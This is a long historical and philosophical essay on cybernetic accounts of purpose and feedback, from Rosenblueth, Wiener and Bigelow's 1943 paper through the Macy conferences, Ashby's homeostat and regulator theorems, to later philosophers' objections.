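Active behaviour may be *purposeful* or *purposeless*. It is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which Rosenblueth and colleagues define as a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful, and its final condition is contact with a ship. A roulette wheel is purposeless because its makers designed it to favour no result. A clock is also purposeless, because although it has a use and runs in an orderly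 way, it does not move towards a final condition. A gun likewise has a use but no goal of its own, since one can fire it at nothing in particular. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore distinguish between having a use and behaving purposefully. They also call purposeless behaviour "random", which does not suit the clock's orderly movement.

Purposeful behaviour may work with or without *feedback*. Rosenblueth and colleagues note that engineers use the word in two ways. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output returns as input; their example is an amplifier in which the returning signal adds to the original. In the narrow sense, which they adopt, the object's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does. This is negative feedback, and they call behaviour controlled by it *teleological*.

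"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives a snake striking at a frog as an example of purposeful behaviour without feedback. The strike is so quick that a signal from the eye probably could not reach the muscles through the nervous system in time to change it. If the frog moves during the strike, the snake misses. Continuous feedback works better, especially when the goal is moving.

Feedback behaviour may be *predictive* or *non-predictive*. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to, with no sign that it anticipates the source's path. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because a scent provides information about space but not about time.

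Predictive behaviour has different *orders*, depending on how many paths the animal must foresee. The cat foresees one path, that of the mouse. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a bow requires a higher order still. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the nervous systems of rats and dogs may not allow third-order or fourth-order predictions, and that this may be part of what separates other mammals from humans. They offer no experiment in support. They also never mention anti-aircraft guns, which would have been a natural example. Mindell thinks wartime secrecy helps to explain the paper's biological examples and philosophical tone.

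Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admit that each division in their classification of behaviour picks out one feature arbitrarily and that other classifications are possible. They chose this one because it draws attention to purpose and prediction and applies equally to machines and living things. It treats the two alike only in their behaviour, not in their internal structure. They write that organisms are made mostly of proteins and other colloids, while machines are mostly metal, and that the best model of a cat is another cat.

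### The patient with the glass of water

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light. Like the helmsman's ship when the gain is too high, it swings more and more widely until it misses the light.

Rosenblueth and colleagues then describe a patient with cerebellar disease who shows no obvious problem with movement at rest. When he tries to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. Because this resembles the behaviour of a machine with undamped feedback, they suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback mechanisms in purposeful movement.

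They meant the case to show that the comparison between people and machines is more than superficial. Many mechanisms could bring a glass to a mouth, but growing oscillation is a characteristic fault of feedback loops. The hand is also steady at rest and starts to shake when the patient tries to reach a goal. A badly adjusted loop would explain this pattern, while weak or damaged muscles would not obviously explain it. In 1948 Wiener added a contrasting case, in which the trouble is too little feedback instead of too much. Patients with tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis that damages the spinal nerves, lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot pick up a pencil properly unless they watch their hand.

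Wiener called purpose tremor "a most significant confirmation" of the hypothesis. If his memory of the conversation is right, he and Bigelow predicted the symptom before they knew it existed, which makes it better evidence than an analogy thought up afterwards. It is still only a resemblance, because nobody had measured the delay or the gain in a patient's arm and shown that they would produce those swings. At most, the case supports the claim that feedback guides some voluntary movements, and Wiener claimed no more than that in 1948.

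### Does every purpose need feedback?

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", yet their classification includes purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake striking at a frog.

The next sentence of the paper suggests a solution. It says that to reach a goal, an object needs signals from the goal "at some time". The snake has to see the frog before it strikes, so it does receive a signal, though not during the strike. But this is not feedback in the sense the paper has just adopted, because before the strike the snake has made no movement towards the frog and so has no error to correct. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also describes a machine that someone has set to hit a lamp although it cannot detect light. This example is harder to reconcile with the requirement, because only the person who aimed the machine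 receives a signal from the lamp.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies throwing a stone at a moving target as predictive behaviour, which is a kind of feedback behaviour, but nobody can correct a stone in flight. The thrower can adjust his aim until he lets go, and he can watch where the stone lands and throw the next one differently. Feedback may therefore govern the aiming, or a series of throws, without governing the flight of any one stone. The same is true of anti-aircraft fire, which needs prediction because a shell cannot change course once fired.

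The simplest reading is that the paper contains two definitions. Behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, and it is teleological if the remaining error controls it. The snake's strike meets only the looser definition. Once under way, it also fails James's test, because nothing the frog does will change its path. The stricter definition was new in 1943, and the cybernetic account of goals depends on it.

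### Voluntary action seen from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues worried that almost any behaviour "may be interpreted" by somebody as directed to a goal. They replied that the concept of purpose rests on our awareness of "voluntary activity", and that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact". Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to their mouth, and the muscle movements follow. An experimenter who stimulates the motor areas of the brain produces a movement without a purpose, because the stimulation triggers only the output.

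This is hard to reconcile with their method. Awareness is neither an input nor an output, and where a movement starts in the brain is part of the internal structure they had promised to leave out. Even their classification of the snake depends on how fast nerves conduct.

One could defend Rosenblueth and colleagues by separating where a concept comes from and how we apply it. People first learned about heat by feeling warm, but a thermometer measures it without feeling anything. Similarly, we might get the idea of purpose from our own actions and then look for it in the behaviour of other things. This works quite well for feedback, because an observer can move a light while a light-seeking machine is approaching it and see whether the machine turns. It works less well for purpose in the looser sense. Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that their definition of purposeful behaviour is vague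 and "operationally largely meaningless", but they keep it because they find it useful.

The passage also complicates Galison's interpretation. If Wiener had already believed in 1943 that intention is only self-correcting motion, he would have had no reason to appeal to awareness. The appeal suggests that he and his colleagues still started from the ordinary experience of deciding to do something. Philosophers, beginning with Richard Taylor in 1950, pressed them on what remained of purpose without that experience.

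### Purpose without a theory of causes

In an unpublished essay from about 1910–1913, which Cesaroni and Ferrari (2024) quote in *Il problema delle finalità nel vivente, nella macchina e nella società*, Wiener wrote that a fully developed science would have no place for teleology. In 1943 he and his co-authors accepted teleology, but in a narrower sense of the word. They argued that scientists who rejected teleology because it implied backward causation had also discarded the useful concept of purpose.

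*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* puts causality "beyond the scope of this essay" and calls purposefulness "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Its last paragraph describes causality as a one-way relation and says that teleology is concerned with behaviour instead. The paper does hold that a teleological system can be fully deterministic, so that its past settles what it will do. But it does not argue that feedback replaces a future cause with circular causation, in which one variable affects a second and the second later affects the first. Asaro uses language from the years after 1943 when he explains negative feedback as a "circular causal loop" in *An historical essay on cybernetics*.

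The examples in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" are nevertheless easy to explain causally. The machine that follows a light corrects its course as Holt's swimming creature does, and every cause in the loop comes before its effect.

The paper's phrase "signals from the goal" makes this hard to see. For the torpedo, "the goal" can mean the ship, which sends out signals, or the collision, which cannot because it has not happened yet. Only the second meaning applies when there is no object to aim at. Perry's creature gets no signals from the pin it is hunting for, because the pin does not exist. A thermostat in a cold room gets no signals from a room at 20 degrees and works only from its dial setting and thermometer reading. Rosenblueth and colleagues come closer to describing such cases when they define the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted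 as the purpose". But they do not say what in the machine or the animal stands for that final state.

### Wiener's book and the British parallels

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener explicitly described some of the nervous system's most characteristic activities as "circular processes", which pass out through the muscles and return through the senses. He also broadened the idea of a goal to include any pattern that a motion is meant to follow, not only a final condition, so a ship's rudder following the wheel now clearly counts as goal-directed. His largest addition was the *message*, a series of measurable events in time, which may travel through wires, levers or nerves. An error signal is a message, so the study of control became part of the study of communication. Wiener gave little credit to earlier engineers. Mindell points out that Wiener never cited Sperry, Minorsky, Black, Nyquist or Hazen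 in his writings on cybernetics.

In Britain, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik was developing similar ideas. In *The Nature of Explanation*, also published in 1943, he proposed that the brain contains a small-scale model of the world and uses it to try out actions before taking them. If so, an animal's present model of a possible future can affect what it does now. Craik also did military research on how people track targets. In papers published after his death in 1945, he described the human operator as a servomechanism that makes corrections about every half second.

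The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had started even earlier. Asaro considers Ashby's 1940 paper the first to bring together the central concepts of cybernetics. Ashby took Cannon's homeostasis as his model and asked how a purely physical mechanism could adapt. On Asaro's account, the mechanism's goal is to keep certain essential variables within limits. When one of them strays outside, the mechanism changes other things at random until the variable returns. Ashby called this a "functional circuit" and only later recognised it as feedback. His mechanism could find by trial and error a way of correcting errors, which an engineer has to build into a torpedo.

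## Circular causation and stability, 1946 to 1956

In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called causality a one-way relation and left it out of their account of purpose. Three years later they and their associates were discussing "circular causal" systems. The phrase raised the question, which the 1943 paper had avoided, of how causation can be circular if causes come before their effects.

### The Macy conferences

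Asaro recounts that in January 1945 the three men formed a group called the Teleological Society with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, the logician Walter Pitts and a few others. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity in New York, then sponsored ten conferences between 1946 and 1953, which McCulloch chaired. Regular members included the mathematician John von Neumann, the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, and Kurt Lewin, who died shortly before the third conference. At the first conference, Wiener spoke about self-regulating machines and Rosenblueth about purposive behaviour.

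The organisers had trouble naming their subject. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary*, the first conference was on "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems", and the next two were on "Teleological Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems". In October 1947 "teleological" was dropped and the title became "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems", which Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, gives for the whole series. In 1949 the physicist Heinz von Foerster found this title daunting and suggested using Wiener's new word "cybernetics". The others agreed so warmly that Wiener left the room to hide his tears. From 1950 "circular causal" was kept in the subtitle.

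The members seem to have used the phrase more than they analysed it. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a historian of the conferences, sorted the discussions by topic. He counted 17 on logical machines as models of the brain and the computer, 11 on communication, and one on general epistemology, but had no category for causation. His count is rough, since only the last five conferences have published proceedings. F. S. C. Northrop, the one philosopher among the regular members, rarely spoke after the first meeting.

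Rosenblueth and Bigelow had also become stricter about mental language. In 1943 they had based the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary activity. In 1951 a guest, Herbert Birch, distinguished mere behaviour from "true communication", which he thought involved anticipation and intention. They told him these were vague mentalist notions with no place in their kind of research.

Many people outside the Macy group first heard of circular causation at a conference on "Teleological Mechanisms", which the social scientist Lawrence Frank held at the New York Academy of Sciences on 21 and 22 October 1946. The Academy published the papers in 1948. Taylor (1988), in *Technocratic Optimism, H. T. Odum, and the Partial Transformation of Ecological Metaphor*, calls the conference in effect an "open house" for the Macy group. Frank predicted that social scientists would probably make "amazing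 advances" once they learned to think in terms of circular causal processes. Wiener spoke next, followed by the Yale ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, and McCulloch gave the closing paper, which he had written with Pitts.

McCulloch and Pitts wrote in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that the conference had asked what feature of a machine gives it a goal, and had found the answer in "activity in closed circuits". They added that by 1850 French physiologists understood a reflex as an activity that starts with a change in some part of the body, passes through the central nervous system and returns to the same part, where it reduces or reverses the change. A governor does the same to changes in a steam engine's speed. McCulloch had explained in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945) that later researchers overlooked the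 circuit because part of it runs outside the nervous system, where there is no nerve to trace. Dewey had criticised the reflex arc in 1896 for much the same omission.

### Hutchinson's ecological loops

According to Taylor, Hutchinson's paper "Circular Causal Systems in Ecology" treated groups of living things and their surroundings as systems of feedback loops that are "self-correcting within limits". Some of the loops are purely physical. For example, if carbon dioxide builds up in the air, more of it dissolves in the oceans, which slows the build-up. Other loops are biological. As a population fills a limited space, its members get in one another's way and the population grows more slowly.

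Hutchinson described crowding with the logistic equation, a standard formula for population growth. A simplified version in yearly steps shows how such a loop works. Suppose an island can feed 1,000 rabbits. Let N be the number of rabbits this year, and let r be the rate at which they would multiply if they had plenty of room. Then

next year's number = N + rN(1 − N/1,000).

When there are few rabbits, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows at nearly the full rate. At 1,000 rabbits the bracket is zero and growth stops. Above 1,000 the bracket is negative and the population falls.

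If r is 0.5 and there are 900 rabbits, the numbers in successive years are 900, 945, 971 and 985. If r is 3.2, they are 900, 1,188, 473, 1,271, 169, 618 and 1,373. The next year the formula gives a negative number, which means the rabbits have died out. Fast breeders overshoot because each year's growth depends on how crowded the island was at the start of the year, much as a helmsman oversteers when he acts on an old compass reading.

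Hutchinson wrote that when a system goes beyond its limits, violent oscillations drive some of its members to extinction, and a new system without them takes its place. He inferred that natural systems must have ways of damping their oscillations, or they would not have lasted. But a lake may also have lasted by luck, because no large disturbance has reached it yet, and this possibility weakens his inference.

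The rabbits are also a hard case for the cybernetic account of goals. The island has negative feedback, since any shortfall below 1,000 rabbits leads to growth that reduces it. But nothing on the island counts the rabbits or compares their number with 1,000. That figure follows from how much grass there is and how much a rabbit eats. Most people would hesitate to say that the island has a goal.

### A circle of variables and a line of events

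A diagram of a heated room shows a circle, with one arrow from temperature to heating and another from heating back to temperature. If we add times, the circle opens out into a line:

temperature at 12.00 → heating at 12.01 → temperature at 12.02 → heating at 12.03

Asaro describes feedback as an action A with an effect B, which leads to a new action A′ with a new effect B′. *Circular causation* means only that the same variables, such as temperature and heating, recur in this sequence. Each event happens once and affects only later events, so no event helps to cause itself.

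Temperature affects heating and heating affects temperature, so the question of which is the cause has no single answer. McCulloch and Pitts thought that in such circuits it makes little sense to ask whether the bird or the egg came first. But we can often trace a particular change to a disturbance, or to someone who moved the dial. For example, the heating might come on at 12.01 because the room was too cold at 12.00, and the room might be cold because someone opened a window at 11.50. The window is outside the loop because the heater has no effect on it.

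*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes Frank's statement that we "punctuate the order of events more or less arbitrarily". He was right that we can start describing a loop at any point. In a long quarrel, for example, each person can truthfully say they were only replying, but the order of their remarks is the same whoever describes it.

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) explained how to find the causal arrows between variables by experiment. In Watt's governor, if the flow of steam is held constant, changing the engine's speed moves the weights in or out, but moving the weights doesn't change the speed. So there is an arrow from speed to weights and none in the other direction. The same test on the other pairs of variables gives an arrow from weights to steam and another from steam to speed, which completes the circle. The method requires no special theory of causes, and none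 of the arrows it finds points backwards in time.

Without such experiments, a loop can be misleading. In the earlier example of the heated room, the heating adds twice as many degrees on the colder day as on the milder one, yet the room ends up a degree cooler. Someone who only compared the two days might conclude that heating cools a room.

Ecologists and sociologists usually cannot hold variables constant. McCulloch and Pitts hoped that these researchers could instead use a statistical method of Wiener's, which compares two long series of measurements and looks for delayed effects in each direction, but they admitted that collecting enough data would take years. Delays can also mislead, because if a third factor affects one variable sooner than the other, the first will seem to cause the second.

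The goal is also part of the sequence of events. At noon the thermostat is already set to 20 degrees, but the room may not reach that temperature until an hour later, if at all. The rabbits' island has no setting, and the present arrangement of grass and appetites plays the same role. McCulloch and Pitts made a similar point about Aristotle's example of an egg that will become a certain kind of bird. "The future does not operate to alter the present", they wrote, and only the energies already in the egg can do that.

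### Is this a new kind of causation?

Some cyberneticians thought they had gone beyond the ordinary idea of cause and effect. As Taylor reads it, the theory Frank introduced in New York was supposed to abolish "the old cause-effect determinism" along with vitalism. In 1976, Bateson called the 1943 paper "a solution to the problem of purpose". According to Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*, the 1943 paper complicated or even replaced the older picture of causation with a circle of purposes and behaviours. In the older picture, causes act on effects as one billiard ball strikes another, and the effect never acts back on its cause.

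The other view is that feedback is ordinary causation in a particular arrangement. Ashby's procedure supports this view, since each arrow in the diagram of the governor passes the same test as any other causal claim. The 1943 paper also allowed that a machine with feedback could be fully deterministic.

The variables in a feedback loop affect each other with a delay. In a heated room, the thermometer takes time to respond and the heat takes time to spread. Even a rigid lever in a governor passes on a push with a very slight delay. The variables can seem to determine each other at the same moment because one has to solve for the temperature and the heating together to find where the room settles. But those equations describe a room that has stopped changing, and leave out how it got there.

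The case that cybernetics offered something new looks stronger if it concerns explanation. Ashby listed the six links in a gas thermostat. The temperature changes the size of a capsule, the capsule moves a lever, the lever turns a tap, the tap changes the flow of gas, the flow changes the flame, and the flame changes the temperature. If an engineer reverses the lever, a thermostat that corrected errors will enlarge them. If he also reverses the tap, it will correct them again. He can know how five of the links work and still be unable to tell whether the thermostat is stable. Ashby added that two stable systems may become unstable when joined, and that two unstable ones may form a stable whole.

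Stability is therefore a property of the loop, not of any of its parts. This view differs from holism, which takes wholes at face value without analysing them (Ryan, 2008, *What is a Systems Approach?*). Ashby analysed the thermostat and could say which combinations of links would work. Explaining stability this way doesn't require a new relation between one event and the next.

### Ashby's goals without a target

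Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had defined teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by its error, whereas Ashby began with stability. His definition starts with a chosen region of possible states. A system's behaviour is stable in that region if it never leaves once inside. For example, if someone heats a thermostatic bath from its setting of 37 °C to 40 °C and the thermostat works, one can predict that the temperature will stay between about 36 and 40 °C. If someone has fitted a part backwards, the only limit one can predict is the melting point of the solder.

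On this account, a goal is a state or set of states that a system returns to after a disturbance. An observer can find the goal by displacing the system and watching where it goes, without looking for a dial or a comparator. Ashby knew that thermostats and radar-controlled searchlights respond to their own errors, but he treated them as examples of this more general tendency to return. The rabbits' island is another example, and so is a pendulum. Ashby was willing to call the pendulum goal-seeking, although philosophers later used it as an objection to definitions of this kind. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* excludes the pendulum by requiring that a goal-directed system actively intervene to keep a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium.

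Ashby's approach suits living things that seem to have no exact target, as in Cannon's account of blood sugar. Ashby's *essential variables* are quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive. One is body temperature, whose limits Principia Cybernetica Web puts at roughly 35 and 40 °C.

Ashby also wanted to explain learning, and a fixed feedback loop cannot learn. When a student first uses a compound microscope and sees the object too far to the right, she has to push the slide further right to centre it. At first her ordinary corrections move the object further from the centre, so in effect her loop has become one of positive feedback. After a few days she makes the correct movements easily, so something in her nervous system must have reversed the link between what she sees and how she moves her hand. Ashby asked what sort of machine could reverse such a link for itself.

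Ashby's answer developed the trial-and-error mechanism of his 1940 paper. When an essential variable passes a limit, the machine changes its own connections at random until it finds a set that keeps the variable within bounds. He called such a system *ultrastable* and compared the process to natural selection, because unstable arrangements cause their own replacement while stable ones remain.

### The homeostat

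Ashby built a machine of this kind in 1947 and called it the homeostat. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit produces a current proportional to how far its magnet has turned from the centre. The current goes to the other three units, where it pushes their magnets one way or the other. If the strengths and directions of these pushes are suitably matched, the four magnets settle at the centre and return there when someone displaces them. If not, they swing away faster and faster.

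When a magnet has turned about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a switch starts stepping through 25 positions. Each position gives the unit's incoming currents different strengths and directions, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping until the magnet comes back. The homeostat's four switches have 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations.

In one run Ashby connected a single unit to itself. He pushed the magnet aside and it returned to the centre. Then he reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung to its limit, the switch moved, and the first new position happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed and the fourth worked. The second reversal had restored the original wiring, so the switch position from the start of the run would have worked too. But the homeostat keeps no record of earlier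 solutions, so it had to search again.

In another run, Ashby tested the machine with a difficulty he had not thought of when he built it. Three units were working together stably when he joined two of their magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could move only as a pair. The system became unstable and searched until it found a stable combination. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new combination had depended on it.

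Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons backwards, it will increase every roll until the plane crashes. A homeostat connected backwards would also increase the roll, but only until the roll reached a limit. It would then try other connections.

Random search, however, is slow when many connections must be right at once. If 20 connections each have an even chance of being right, the machine will need about a million trials on average to get them all right together. Ashby accepted that his principle was inadequate for large systems in which everything affects everything else, and he devoted later chapters to systems whose parts can adapt separately. When he presented the homeostat at the 1952 Macy conference, Bigelow and Pitts pressed him to explain in what sense it learned.

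His first example from nature was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the zoologist Herbert Jennings had studied. If an experimenter releases a cloud of carmine grains over it, the animal bends to one side. If the grains keep coming, it reverses the beating of its cilia to drive them away, and if that fails too, it contracts. Like the homeostat, it abandons a reaction that does not work. But *Stentor* usually tries its reactions in much the same order, so its search is not random, and presumably natural selection has partly shaped that order.

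The homeostat still relies on a standard set by its designer. Its magnets need no target, but Ashby built its relay to close at about 45 degrees, replacing a reference value with a limit.

### When goals conflict

An animal has many goals at once, and they can require opposite actions. McCulloch and Pitts gave the example of swallowing and breathing in, which would kill an animal if it did both together. They concluded that when two feedback circuits conflict, one must be able to inhibit the other.

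In his 1945 paper, McCulloch had shown that circuits serving different ends need not form a ranking. An animal might have three such circuits, A, B and C, connected so that when two are active, A inhibits B, B inhibits C, and C inhibits A. The animal would then prefer A's end to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. McCulloch calculated that a nervous system of six neurons would be enough for this. No theory that gives each end a numerical value could predict the animal's choices, because A's value would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

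McCulloch and Pitts reported, without naming the experiment, that nearly all hungry rats prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food. Economists would normally call such preferences inconsistent, but McCulloch thought they showed "consistency of an order too high" for a single scale. He described only choices between two goals at a time and did not work out what the animal would do if all three circuits were active.

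This circle is a pattern of circuits that inhibit one another. Unlike in a feedback loop, no signal has to travel round it. For the cybernetic account of goals, this means that each loop's error determines how the animal pursues one end, but the errors alone do not determine which end it pursues.

### The law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby asked how much a regulator can achieve, whatever its design. He used *variety* to mean the number of different states something can take. The table shows a room that faces three kinds of weather and has equipment with three settings.

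| Weather | Heater on | Both off | Cooler on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Comfortable | Too cold | Far too cold |
| Mild | Too hot | Comfortable | Too cold |
| Hot | Far too hot | Too hot | Comfortable |

With all three settings, a regulator that chooses correctly can keep the room comfortable in any weather. Without the cooler, the best it can do on a hot day is turn everything off, and the room will still be too hot, so there are at least two outcomes. If the equipment is stuck on one setting, there are three.

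In each column of this table, different weather always leads to a different outcome. Whenever that is so,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

Ashby summarised his *law of requisite variety* by saying that only variety can destroy variety. To keep a single outcome despite 100 different disturbances, a regulator needs at least 100 different responses.

The law depends on the condition about the columns. If thick walls keep the room comfortable on both mild and hot days with everything off, two responses are enough for three kinds of weather. The law also sets only the minimum number of responses needed. A regulator with enough responses may still produce the wrong one or receive information about the weather too late. An ordinary thermostat does not sense the weather and acts only after the room's temperature has begun to change, so it cannot keep that temperature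 perfectly constant however many settings the heater has.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem that became famous as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They measured how good a regulator was by the *entropy* of the outcomes, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes become more varied and more evenly spread. The best regulator, by this measure, keeps this entropy lowest.

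The table can illustrate the main step of the proof. Suppose that on mild days a regulator sometimes turns both the heater and the cooler off, which makes the room comfortable, and sometimes turns on the heater, which makes it too hot. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. So the best regulator produces only one outcome in each kind of weather. If two responses to the same weather produce the same outcome, it can drop one without loss. The simplest of the best regulators therefore follows a fixed rule with one response for each state, such as heater for cold, both off for mild, and cooler for hot. Conant and Ashby called such a rule a model of the system.

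This is a much weaker sense of "model" than the slogan suggests. The rule has three lines, and the regulator could not use it to predict tomorrow's temperature or work out what would happen in a different room. If one response were best in every kind of weather, the "model" would not distinguish hot days from cold ones. The theorem also covers only the simplest of the best regulators, so others may do equally well while varying their responses for no reason. Low entropy does not mean a good result, because the temperature of a room heated to 40 degrees every day has an entropy of zero.

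The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond directly to the state of the system. Most animals must infer what is happening from incomplete signals and memory. They would have most use for the kind of model Craik described in 1943, on which they could try out actions in advance, but Conant and Ashby did not show that such animals must have one.

A different theorem, published by Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham in 1976, supports a stronger claim about a narrower class of systems. Roughly speaking, to remove all the error that a lasting disturbance causes, and to keep doing so when the system's properties change slightly, a controller must contain something that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance. The simplest case is integral control, which can hold a ship on course against a steady crosswind. The controller can counter a constant wind because it can produce a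 constant output even when no error is left.

In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) draw on both results. They want to use the 1970 theorem to design "world models", the compressed internal representations that some artificial intelligence systems use to predict their surroundings. They describe good regulation as a one-to-one match between the states of the regulator and those of the system. Conant and Ashby's theorem does not require such a close match, since a regulator can respond in the same way to two kinds of weather.

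Alicea and colleagues also argue that a regulator with far more states than the system it regulates performs badly, because the extra states create ambiguity. In Ashby's table, however, a regulator with an extra column can still use the old ones. Extra states can make it harder to learn which response to use, but the law of requisite variety does not cover learning.

They then question whether regulation involves purpose at all. They argue that a regulator's behaviour may look purposeful when it is only matching the states of the system it is coupled to, and they propose defining intelligence as "embodied non-purposeful good regulation". In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had chosen to call much the same kind of behaviour purposeful.

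## Philosophers' objections and the replies, 1950 to the present

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought "purposeful" was the wrong word for behaviour controlled by feedback. His criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder appeared together in the October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science, which had published the original paper. Philosophers have argued about much the same points ever since, with better examples.

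### The exchange of 1950

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, argued that the definitions Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave in 1943 cover too much. They defined behaviour as any change in a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a rock "behaves" whenever a bird flies past it. They defined a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite correlation with something else, but they used the word "correlation" only once and did not define it. Taylor took it in its ordinary sense, as some mutual relation between things, and on that reading almost everything that moves reaches a goal. One of their own examples of a thing without a purpose was a clock, but a clock that runs down at ten past three has reached a final condition and stands in a definite relation to everything else in the room.

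Answering that stopping is not what a clock is for relies on the purposes of the people who make and use clocks, and Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly borrowing a human one. He also thought the definition was too narrow, because people pursue things that they never reach or that do not exist. In such cases there is no final condition and nothing to be correlated with.

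In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor did "emphatically object" to almost everything in their earlier paper. They argued that if "purpose" is to be a scientific term, one must be able to recognise a purpose from what a thing does, without speculating about how it is built. They imagined a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. An analysis of the car's movements would be much the same whether a driver or a set of sensors and motors was steering it. They saw no reason to grant a purpose in the first case and deny it in the second.

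The car is a much better candidate for purposeful behaviour than the clock, because it turns when the man turns. But its movements do not establish what the purpose is, since a driver who wanted to frighten the man, or to give him back his wallet, would follow the same route until the last few metres. Rosenblueth and Wiener also abandoned part of the original position in their reply. The 1943 paper had based the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary activity, but they now held that human beings, as objects of scientific study, do not differ from machines.

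In his rejoinder Taylor agreed that he should have stated his own view. He held that behaviour is purposeful if it results from a desire for some future state and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. He used "desire" and "belief" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that we do not find out our own purposes by watching what we do, as we would have to if purpose were only a pattern in behaviour.

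This is the folk-psychological account again, and it accounts easily for the jogger but not at all for the embryo. That counts against it only if a growing embryo has a purpose, which Taylor would have denied. The two sides disagreed partly about which cases a theory of purpose has to cover, and more examples could not have settled that. Moulyn complained in a short note, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1951), that the exchange had overlooked the psychological side of the problem, which seems unfair to Taylor.

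Also in October 1950, C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff published *Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics*, which made choice the mark of purpose. A thermostat acts differently only when the temperature differs, whereas something with a purpose can pursue the same end by different means in the same surroundings, as a commuter may take the bus or the train on identical mornings. By this test, a homing torpedo has a function but no purpose. The test is difficult to apply because one has to be sure that nothing relevant differed between the two mornings, either inside the commuter or outside. It may also count as purposive some machines it was meant to exclude. Ashby's homeostat, for example, set its connections from a table of random numbers, so it could respond to the same disturbance in different ways.

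### Searching for what is not there

Rosenblueth and colleagues had written that an object needs signals from its goal to reach it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the counterexample of a salmon that swims back from the sea towards the stream where it hatched, although the stream has dried up. The salmon's journey still has a goal, but a stream that no longer exists sends no signals, so the goal cannot depend on them. Israel Scheffler made the same objection in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1958) with a cat that crouches in front of an empty mousehole.

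One reply is to look at what the animal would do in other circumstances. If there were a mouse in the hole, the cat would pounce on it, and this shows what the cat is waiting for. The reply keeps the definition purely behavioural and works for the salmon too, but it fails when the goal is impossible. For centuries people tried to use a ruler and compass to construct a square equal in area to a given circle. Nobody can do this, so there are no circumstances in which they would have succeeded.

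A behavioural test can also identify the wrong goal. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 30 °C, but the heater is too weak to warm the room above 24. If a window blows open for ten minutes, the room cools and then climbs back to 24. An observer who knew only the temperatures would conclude that 24 was the goal. Bedau argues more generally in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a faulty system may return to the wrong state as reliably as a sound one returns to the right state, and a behavioural test will then identify the wrong goal. With a stronger heater the room would reach 30, but nobody would treat that as the deciding experiment unless they already knew from the dial that the original heater was inadequate.

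The more popular reply is that the goal is represented inside the system. A salmon remembers the smell of its home stream. It can compare the water around it with that memory and keep swimming until the two match. The memory exists now, whether or not the stream does. Feedback can therefore still explain the behaviour, with the error being the difference between what the fish senses and what it remembers. From 1960, psychologists built models of human behaviour on this arrangement. Okasha adds that such a representation need not be conscious, since cognitive scientists already describe many states of the nervous system as unconscious representations.

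This reply conflicts with the method of the 1943 paper, which was to relate outputs to inputs and leave out internal structure. If the goal is a stored value, two animals can behave identically while searching for different things, and only their internal states will distinguish them. Okasha concludes that it is better to abandon "the behaviorist pretence" and define goals by internal factors.

Behaviour can still provide evidence about those factors, although it is easy to misread. Okasha describes *Portia*, a genus of spiders that hunt other spiders. A *Portia* often has to lose sight of its prey to get round an obstacle. It scans the terrain first and then takes a sensible detour, so it seems to be following a plan. But experiments showed that it follows a simple rule about the horizontal lines in its field of view. An animal can therefore head for something that has gone out of sight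 without having an inner picture of it.

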